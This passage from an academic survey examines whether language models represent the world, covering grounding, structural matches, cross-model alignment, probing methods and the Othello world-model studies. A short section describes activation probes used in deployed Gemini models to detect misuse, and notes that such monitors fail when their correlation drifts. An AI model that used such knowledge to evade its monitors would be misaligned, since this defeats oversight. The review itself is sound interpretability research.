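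Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, solves the grounding problem. On their view, a state is grounded in this way only if it carries information about the thing and a process such as training selected it because it carries that information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

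They think the information requirement is easy to meet because the people who wrote the training text interacted with the world. Most of us know of enriched uranium only from others, but we can still think about it. Williams is more doubtful, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

Selection is the harder requirement. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and its loss falls as it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland, but it still correctly predicts what people write, so pre-training would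 not discourage the answer. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on fine-tuning, the later training that makes chatbots more helpful, harmless and accurate. If this training favours accurate answers, it preserves internal states that help the model give them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. Williams agrees that fine-tuning can give a model the task of telling the truth.

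But the Kraków case is a problem here too, because raters who had missed the news would prefer "Warsaw". In the usual method, a second network learns to predict the raters' preferences, and its scores guide the training. The facts therefore affect the model only through what the raters believe and how well the second network imitates them. If the raters check their facts, it is reasonable to say that the model's states survived because they tracked the truth, but if the raters go by what sounds right, the states may have survived because they tracked that instead.

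Training a model to predict text can also select for internal states that track something beyond the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for this tentatively, using models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Which moves are legal depends on the position, so a model that tracks the position will predict better, and researchers have found states in such models that encode the position and affect the predictions. Williams describes a similar possibility, in which a model imitates a writer who is bad at geography by first working out a country's true capital and then naming a different city. The loss would reward only the final text, but the state for the true capital would have survived training because it matched the facts.

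The board game is a convenient example because the list of moves determines the position. For the same reason, someone could describe the network's state as a summary of the text so far, and the training history would fit that description just as well. What people write about capital cities can differ from what is true, so an experiment could in principle show which of the two a state follows.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it may be a step towards understanding but is probably not enough for it. In a 2026 summary of their argument, they add that a model's contents may be partly "alien" because its training differs so much from human learning. The model might track features that are useful for prediction but match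 no human concept, in which case "cat" and "fur" could both be wrong descriptions of what it represents.

### Maps, and systems that use them

A second family of theories relies on shared structure, the idea behind Ramsey's toy car and Gallistel's clocks. To make it precise, take a map with four dots in a row, standing for Lisbon, Madrid, Rome and Athens. Let *f* be the function that takes each dot to its city. Then *f* is a homomorphism from "left of" to "west of" if, for any two dots *x* and *y*,

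if *x* is left of *y*, then *f*(*x*) is west of *f*(*y*).

Four dots make six pairs, and the condition holds for all six. If the printer swapped the labels for Madrid and Rome, the condition would fail for one pair. An isomorphism is stricter because it pairs the items one to one and requires the relation to hold on one side exactly when it holds on the other. A road map that leaves out minor roads can be a homomorphism without being an isomorphism, because every line on it matches a road but some roads have no line.

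The relation inside the system need not be spatial. Suppose a unit in a language model has activations of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 for the names of the four cities, in the order above. Then the relation "produces a lower activation than" between the names mirrors the relation "is west of" between the cities.

Such matches are easy to find. Anyone free to choose *f* can match any four different activations to the cities by putting the numbers in order, and could match them to the ages of any four siblings in the same way. Researchers usually have less freedom, because they pair the activation for the word "Lisbon" with Lisbon. But even then, activations in random order would put the four cities in order from west to east one time in 24, so in a layer of 1,000 such units, about 42 would match by chance.

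For this reason, hardly anyone thinks a match is enough for representation. The system must also *exploit* the match, as in Gallistel's account. Williams breaks this requirement into two questions.

One question is whether later processing is sensitive to the relation between internal states. Shea imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour and that their colours happen to mirror some relation in the environment. The colours would not represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Language models seem to respond to some relations between activation patterns. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular list of numbers to the activation pattern, which changes the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They then added the same numbers while the model was processing other prompts. A pattern that would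 have produced "China" now produced "Beijing", and one that would have produced "Somalia" produced "Mogadishu". The intervention often raised the capital's rank without making it the top answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

The other question is whether the system succeeds *because* its states match the structure they are supposed to represent. By chance, distances between patterns in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its patterns, the asteroids would not help explain why the frog succeeds in catching flies.

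A language model's activations could represent patterns in word use rather than the things the words describe. Abdou and colleagues found that models trained on text give similar activation patterns to words for similar colours, with a modest but statistically significant match to a standard map of perceived colour. But people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look. The model may therefore rely on the match between its activations and the statistics of colour words, and the match with the colours themselves may be a by-product.

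A model's activation patterns for countries and capitals could match the true pairings or the pairings most common in text. These can differ, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". To find out which match the model exploits, Williams suggests rearranging the patterns to fit one set of pairings more closely, then the other. The model exploits whichever match has the greater effect on its success.

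Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed a city's activation pattern away from its correct coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country, but pushing the pattern towards those coordinates helped only a little. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues did not make the corresponding changes to word statistics, so they have not excluded the rival explanation. Chen and colleagues also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had only learned to predict text. On Williams's view, success for such a model means giving probable answers. An account based on structure therefore still needs the model's history, or something else, to determine what counts as success.

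### Whether agreement between networks shows what they represent

If many networks independently arrived at the same structure, this might suggest that they had found the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They held that as models become larger and more capable, their internal states become more alike, even if one model learned from images and another from text. They thought this happens because all the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

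Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. They gave the images to vision models and the texts to language models, and compared 204 pairs of models. Researchers cannot compare two models' activation patterns number by number, because the layers have different units and often different sizes, so they compare the relations among each model's patterns. For example, if a picture of a cat is close to a picture of a dog in the vision model, they check whether the two captions are close in the language model.

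Some measures of this alignment are global. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, measures how well the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model agree with those in the other. Others are local, such as mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, which calculates the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. If six of the ten captions closest to the cat caption belong to the ten pictures closest to the cat picture, that input scores 0.6.

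Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which size can inflate these scores. One is that wide layers raise the global scores, because chance similarities add up across many units. They proved that the level of CKA expected by chance grows roughly with the ratio of units to inputs, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in their comparisons. The neighbour score has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1), or 10/1,023, which is about 1 per cent whatever the layer width.

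Depth can raise the similarity score between two models because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The best of 1,600 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144, even if the models have nothing in common.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recalculated the best score. After doing this many times, they knew what scores unrelated data would produce. They took a value τ that shuffled data would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and replaced each real score *s* with

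(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

counting negative results as zero. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and a perfect score remains 1.

After the correction, the global measures no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly match in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

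These proofs concern scores that compare two networks, whereas Landau and Keren describe correlations between activations and features. But their main objection does not depend on this distinction. They argue that even perfect alignment would not determine content, because it shows only that two systems organise their inputs alike. It leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. Two copies of the same untrained network are perfectly aligned, but comparing them does not reveal what either represents. If two classifiers both contained unit B, which responds to indoor scenes, their agreement would not make B a cat detector.

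Agreement between a vision model and a language model counts against "pattern of pixels" as the content. Captions contain no pixels and pictures contain no words, so whatever the two models share presumably concerns what the picture shows. The agreement does not settle whether the content is cats or fur, which occur together in both pictures and captions, and it does not show that either model uses the shared arrangement. Landau and Keren accept the more modest claim that different models develop similar useful structures. To find out what the structures represent, they recommend studying what each one does in a particular task.

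### What the investigator wants to explain

Egan doubts that any special relation fixes content. On Egan's deflationary account, a computational theory describes the mathematical function a system computes. For unit A, this is a weighted sum of the incoming activations followed by a ReLU, and A would compute the same function in a world without cats. The claim that A represents cats is a gloss rather than part of the theory. It connects the mathematics to the ability someone wants to understand.

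Different purposes can then call for different glosses. Someone explaining how the classifier sorts pets will say that A represents cats. Someone explaining why it misses hairless breeds may find "fur" more useful, and an engineer working on the camera may prefer "a certain pattern of light and dark". On this view, there need not be any further fact about which gloss is right.

Critics say that deflationism is unstable, and Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes the dilemma they pose. If calling something a representation is only a convenient gloss, deflationism is hard to distinguish from the view that the brain contains no representations. If being a representation is something more substantial, an ordinary definition of representation could include the investigator's purposes, and deflationism would be one more theory of the usual kind.

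Richmond proposes asking what scientists can do with the notion of representation instead of what a representation is. An ecologist can explain a change in fish populations by a loss of trees without being able to define "fish" or "tree". Richmond thinks we can likewise understand how explanations that mention representations work without defining "representation".

In Richmond's account, the notion of representation lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies, contains a pin that moves in a slot. Researchers say that this part represents the uneven motion of the moon, which lets them use what they know about the moon to work out what the gears do. Similarly, researchers who say that a classifier represents edges, then shapes, then cats are using the way shapes depend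 on edges, and cats on shapes, as a hypothesis about the causal steps in the network.

Richmond treats misrepresentation as a kind of idealisation. A researcher who calls A's response to a blurred dog a mistake is setting it aside as a departure from the pattern that matters, much as a mineralogist may call a crystal imperfect because it departs from the type that the theory describes. If the errors are informative, as when people see faces in electrical outlets, the researcher can include them in the model.

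Richmond can reject an attribution if it leads to a bad causal model, so this view does not let scientists say whatever suits them. Richmond discusses brain activity that correlates with both an animal's location and the direction in which it intends to turn. The second correlation exists only because animals preparing to turn tend to move to that side, so it is better to say that the activity represents location. Richmond can similarly reject the claim that unit D represents cats, because D responds to dim photographs and adding a cat without changing the brightness has no effect on it.

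Richmond's view gives no way to say which of two attributions is correct when both make the same predictions. Suppose "cat" and "cat picture" fit every response A could give, and each helps someone understand the classifier. A teleosemanticist can still say that one is wrong because of how A was selected, but Richmond can only ask which is more useful. The two views also differ on the duplicate of a trained language model. Richmond holds that a representational explanation can succeed without selection or design, so if the explanation works for the trained model, it should work equally well for the duplicate.

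Richmond's view also makes it hard to call a pointless attribution false. One could model A accurately by using the corresponding unit in a copy of the network. Richmond accepts that it would be absurd to conclude that one represents the other, and says that this is why the account should not serve as a definition. But without a definition, the most one can say against the attribution is that nobody has a use for it. That may be enough for someone who wants a good model of the classifier, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a language model's state is really about the facts or only about what people say, unless the two readings lead to different predictions, as they do for Canberra and Sydney.

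Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa also resist demands for a definition, but expect research to make the concept clearer. Scientists do not yet know what a good explanation of cognition looks like, so a precise definition would imply that they know more than they do. Favela and Machery mention the gene as another concept that has remained useful, partly because its vagueness lets different disciplines share it.

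Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think there are limits on what content scientists can attribute. If you press on your closed eye, you may see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists still say that the cells represent light, because only the response to light is part of their explanation of vision. A reader of their summary objected that nobody will recognise a successful explanation without knowing what one would look like. The retina example suggests a partial answer, since scientists could settle that case without a general theory of explanation.

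Some pluralists go further and expect several concepts of representation to remain. Sprevak and Fallon report that Poth and Schuster think AI researchers and cognitive scientists mean different things by "representation", with different assumptions about content, error and use. (Sprevak and Fallon also discuss Mallory, who is a pluralist about which parts of a language model represent.) The difference in meaning is harmless as long as each field keeps to its own sense. Landau and Keren object that the Platonic hypothesis mixes senses, because its evidence concerns representations in the engineering sense, in which any activation pattern qualifies, but its conclusion is that models represent reality.

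## Whether decoding a feature shows that it is represented

Most interpretability research is done without settling what determines a state's content. If a probe for "contains a cat" does well on new examples, researchers often conclude that the network represents cats. Whether that follows depends on what "represents" means, and researchers assume an answer when they choose how to train and score a probe.

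### How a linear probe works

For a yes-or-no feature, a linear probe computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>),

where *h* is the activation pattern, *w* is a list of weights, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. The result *p* is the probability the probe gives to "yes". (With more than two labels, the softmax formula that Alain and Bengio used does the same job.)

To train the probe, researchers run the finished network on the labelled inputs and record *h* at one layer for each. They then adjust *w* and *b* to minimize the average of −log(probability of the correct label), without changing the network's weights. In the earlier cat and car example, a probe with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −2.5 gives the pattern for a cat and a car, (7, 1), a probability of 0.92. It gives the pattern for a car alone, (4, −3), a probability of 0.08. Further training would enlarge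 the probe's weights and push these probabilities towards 1 and 0.

Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. If a linear probe does badly even on its own training examples, no other linear probe would have done much better on them. A good score on those examples is less informative, because the probe may have memorised them. The early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per image, which makes memorising easier, so Alain and Bengio kept only a random subset of those numbers. Researchers also test probes on held-out examples to detect memorisation.

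### Information that a reader can use

On the simplest interpretation, a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the feature. But the input carries at least as much information about it, because processing cannot add information (the data-processing inequality).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into an argument against a whole style of research. Let *S* be a sentence, *T* a grammatical property of its words, such as their parts of speech, and BERT(*S*) the activations that the language model BERT produces. Two different sentences will almost certainly produce different activations, because there are so many more possible lists of numbers than sentences. In principle, then, a function BERT<sup>−1</sup> could recover the sentence from the activations. By the data-processing inequality,

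*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT<sup>−1</sup>(BERT(*S*))) = *I*(*T*; *S*).

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal, and BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so an untrained network that kept sentences distinct would hold just as much. If representing a feature means carrying information about it in this sense, there is no point in asking which layer represents parts of speech best or running a probe to find out.

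What people want to know is presumably whether the network has put the information into a convenient form. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise by measuring information relative to a reader. The reader may use only functions from a chosen class *V*, such as all linear probes. Each function takes an activation pattern, or nothing at all, and returns probabilities for the values of the feature *Y*. Then

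*H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *h*) = the smallest average of −log *f*[*h*](*y*) that any *f* in *V* can reach,

and *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y*) is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*h* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *h*).

If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If *V* is restricted, processing the data can increase it. For example, an intercepted message in code has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it until someone decodes it. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. I think *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it better by saying that the inequality still holds, because decoding creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier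 to use.

The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR). Suppose two units are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the feature is "the units differ". The feature has 1 bit of entropy, and the two activations determine it completely, so its mutual information with them is 1 bit.

In the same-or-different task, no linear cut-off on the inputs could separate equal pairs from unequal ones. For the same reason, a linear probe can do no better here than give each answer a probability of 50 per cent every time, so it extracts 0 bits of usable information. A probe with one hidden layer can compare the two units, as the first layer of the hand-built network did, and extract the full bit.

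Someone who allows only linear probes will say that the two units don't represent the difference, and someone who allows a hidden layer will say that they do, even though both agree about every activation. The choice of score also matters. A linear cut-off that outputs "different" whenever at least one unit is on gets three of the four patterns right, so its accuracy makes it seem to have found some information about the difference.

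If the network adds a third unit, *h*₃, that is 1 only when both of the others are, the difference equals *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃, which a linear probe can read perfectly. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the linearly usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Alain and Bengio's probes detected this sort of progress from layer to layer in image classifiers, and mutual information cannot measure it.

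Usable information fits the second of Baker and colleagues' three levels, on which a representation must be easy for later steps to read, but it leaves open which class of decoders to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a layer can have high total information about a feature but little usable information if it encodes the feature in a very non-linear way. The network may still use such a layer effectively. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, producing another encrypted result at each step. The system uses these encrypted states systematically, even though its designers chose the format so that no ordinary reader could make sense of them.

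### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

More complex probes bring a different risk, which is that the probe may compute the feature itself. When the hidden-layer probe computes XOR from two units that merely copy the input, it seems odd to credit the network with that computation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in context as a list of numbers, and trained probes to tag each word in a collection of English text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. Encoding these tags would not help a language model predict text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the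 word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task of predicting random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered the control score to 80.6 per cent and barely changed the real score, at 97.2 per cent. Dropout, the usual way to keep probes simple, did little to improve selectivity.

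Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer had higher accuracy (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier for a probe to identify the word, which is usually enough to predict its tag.

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction behind this method, between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the feature. They argued that probing estimates the mutual information between a feature and the activations. Any probe's average loss gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They also objected that selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly, even though much of knowing a language is remembering words.

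In place of control tasks, they proposed comparing the activations with a simpler function of them. For parts of speech, the natural comparison is the word without its context. They tested a multilingual BERT in eleven languages against fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. In English, parts of speech had 3.61 bits of entropy. A probe on fastText reduced this to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT to 0.23, so the context that BERT adds removed a further 0.16 bits, or about 4 per cent of the original entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but never by more than about 12 per cent.

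BERT's estimated gain was negative in several languages, and lowest in Turkish, at −4.2 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues had proved that the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations contain all the information in the isolated word. They explained that real probes, with limited training data, cannot always extract that information. Their experiments therefore measured usable information after all. They ended by asking for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", which they said was generally lacking, with Xu and colleagues' work as a possible exception.

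*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates a probe by how much it helps compress the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice uses a probe to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The length of the message depends on how well the probe predicts the labels and how much effort it took to get a probe that good. This method doesn't require a sharp line between permitted and forbidden probes.

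*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption behind control tasks. It reports that a method based on prompting the language model scored a surprisingly high 74.48 per cent on random tags, although other tests suggested that this method was the least likely to learn a task by itself. If those tests are right, a control score depends not only on the probe but also on how easily the word can be identified from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers also suggests this.

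Researchers still use and adapt control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching a state into the model will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

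A result like that shows that the activations contain information the probe could not have got from position alone, but not that the model relies on it.

### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT relies on grammatical properties that a probe can decode. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, then edited every activation pattern to remove the directions that the probe read. They repeated this, training a new probe each time on what was left, until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's last step, which predicts words, and measured how often its predictions were still right.

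Removing directions does damage whatever they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT got about 94 per cent of words right. (The figure is so high because BERT could see the words.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
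| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The coarse parts of speech give the clearest evidence of use, because removing them lowered performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about four. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because BERT has only 768 directions at each layer and removing any 738 of them leaves the model very little information to use.

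A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the same answer, yet removing that information made BERT's word predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed word prediction. BERT's last layer therefore represents where phrases begin on the weak view, but these results give no reason to think it does on the strict view, at least for predicting words that BERT can see.

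However, when the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did slightly more harm than removing random directions, by about half a point to a point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer and then just carry the information along. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so information that a later step reads in some other form can survive the deletion.

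### A board inside a model

The best-known case in which decoding and intervention agree is a language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3, D3". The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

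Memorisation cannot explain this, because a model whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02 per cent on games that began with that move.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer. On an untrained copy of the model they were wrong about 27 to 29 per cent of the time, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent.

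*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the non-linear probe may have computed the board from the moves itself. Li and colleagues had some evidence against this. On the untrained model, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time, hardly better than a linear probe. If the non-linear probe could reconstruct the board from any jumbled encoding of the moves, it should have done so there.

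Their stronger evidence came from an intervention in which they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one chosen square had changed, then let the model continue. If the model used its record of the board, its predictions should now be legal for the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of moves wrongly included or left out, relative to the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

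Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to decode the wrong feature. Linear probes reached at most 75 per cent accuracy on "black" and "white", but 99.6 per cent on "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

The change of labels matters because a linear probe cannot compute XOR or its negation. A disc is black if it is mine and it is black's turn, or if it is yours and it is white's turn. If the model stores "mine" along one direction and "black's turn" along another, recovering "black" requires checking whether the two agree, which is the negation of XOR. A researcher who tried only linear probes with the labels "black" and "white" would have concluded that the model had no usable record of the board.

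The new directions also made intervention much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues just added a fixed list of numbers at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. However, the board does not fully explain how the model plays. From about the middle of the game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has shortcuts for crowded boards, though changing the board directions still changed its predictions in the endgame.

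*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tried to avoid trained probes, in case probing had produced the earlier findings. It retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello and checked whether the arrangement of squares inside each one could be matched to the real board without labelled examples. The match reached 99 per cent in the best cases. This supports the claim that the models learn the layout of the board, which is a different feature from who owns each disc.

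### What an untrained network already offers

The Othello studies used untrained networks as a baseline, and probes on such networks can be surprisingly accurate. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. A linear probe was wrong about 8 per cent of the time on the raw pixels but only about 2 per cent on the later random layers, and most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. Random layers mix the pixels in many different ways, and some of the mixtures happen to be easier for a linear probe to classify. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a linear probe could recover the value of one input with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the next-to-last layer of an untrained network.

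Methods without labelled features face the same problem. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each of a layer's activation patterns from a few directions in a large set, and researchers then try to describe what each direction responds to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated scores for how well the descriptions fitted were similar to those for trained models. So a direction can respond to a recognisable kind of text without being something the model learned.

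Probes on untrained networks can give very different baselines. Li and colleagues' linear probes got about 72 per cent of squares right on an untrained Othello model, while Nanda and colleagues report only about 35 per cent for theirs. Guessing each square's most likely state at that point in the game, without looking at any activations, scores 62 per cent. A probe that scores lower than this has probably not extracted the information available in the random network, and it makes the trained network look better by comparison.

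Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing probes with the input instead. For each probe, one sets a *floor*, which is the score that some simple description of the input can reach, and a *ceiling*, which is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One of Garg's examples is a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that probes on the language model Llama-2 could predict where a named place is. For the largest model, the probe explained 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates. But place names contain clues to location, and a predictor that used only short runs of letters from the names explained 61 per cent. With the ceiling set at 100 per cent, the probe closed (91 − 61) / (100 − 61), or 77 per cent, of the gap between the letter-based predictor and the ceiling. For places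 within New York City, the letter-based predictor explained 33 per cent and the probe on the largest model 36 per cent, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

Garg did the same for Othello, using a floor based on who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. When discs are labelled black and white, the floor gets 80 per cent of squares right, more than the linear probe's 74. When they are labelled "mine" and "theirs", the floor gets 81 per cent and the linear probe gets 99, so the probe must be reading something about the flips.

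A floor depends on the learner as much as on the text, since the full text always contains the answer to any question about the board. Floors, like probes, therefore measure usable information, and a more capable learner could raise them. They are still useful because they rule out the possibility that a probe scores well only because the answer is easy to get from the text. Held-out tests and untrained networks don't always rule this out.

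### Features that are easy to miss

The opposite mistake is to overlook a feature that the network uses. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a network they trained to report two features of a list of 0s and 1s. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step computed each as a weighted sum of the same layer's activations, so the two had equal roles in producing the output.

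In that layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in activations and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed two distinct clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one.

The amount of variance a feature contributes is a poor guide to how readable it is. Suppose the easy feature moves the activations by 3 in either direction along one line, and the hard feature moves them by 1 along another. The easy feature contributes nine times as much variance, but a cut-off at zero on each line reads both features without error, and the next layer can make up for the smaller size with a larger weight.

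The same bias affects comparisons between networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features could even look less like one another than like networks trained on easy ones. This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained the hard feature first. Hard features can also be computed in more ways. For example, a network can compute XOR as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two methods produce different activations.

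A labelled probe would have found the hard feature here, but only because the researchers knew what to look for. Interventions don't solve this problem, since researchers usually intervene on states that another analysis has already picked out. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and if changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. Researchers can apply that standard correctly to every state they examine and still get a lopsided picture of the network.

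### Probes as monitors

Some uses of probes don't require a theory of representation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put probes into versions of its Gemini models that the public uses, to detect attempts at misuse. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The probe is useful for this purpose if it flags dangerous requests and not harmless ones, whether or not the model uses the information that the probe reads.

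Even unit E, which copied the cat detector A but had no effect on any later unit, would make an excellent monitor. But it might stop matching A if someone trains the network further. A monitor works only while it stays correlated with what it monitors, so probes that fail on new data are a serious problem even for people who only want detection.

Explaining a network's behaviour takes more than showing that a feature can be decoded from its activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of a chatbot based on Llama-2, and took the probes' success as evidence that the chatbot forms a picture of the user. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but Garg found that a simple classifier given only the words of the conversations was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Language models playing users with the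 given attributes had produced the conversations, which contained many clues to those attributes.

This hardly matters for displaying a user's likely age, where the classifier might do instead. But it matters a good deal for the claim that the chatbot has an internal picture of its user, because we would expect the same scores if the activations merely preserved the wording. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish such a picture nor rule it out. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes for steering the chatbot, and these predicted the attributes slightly less well, at 91 to 96 per cent. Steering gives more direct evidence of what the chatbot uses, so the probe that best predicts a feature may not be the best guide to how the network uses it.

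### An experiment that would separate the two views

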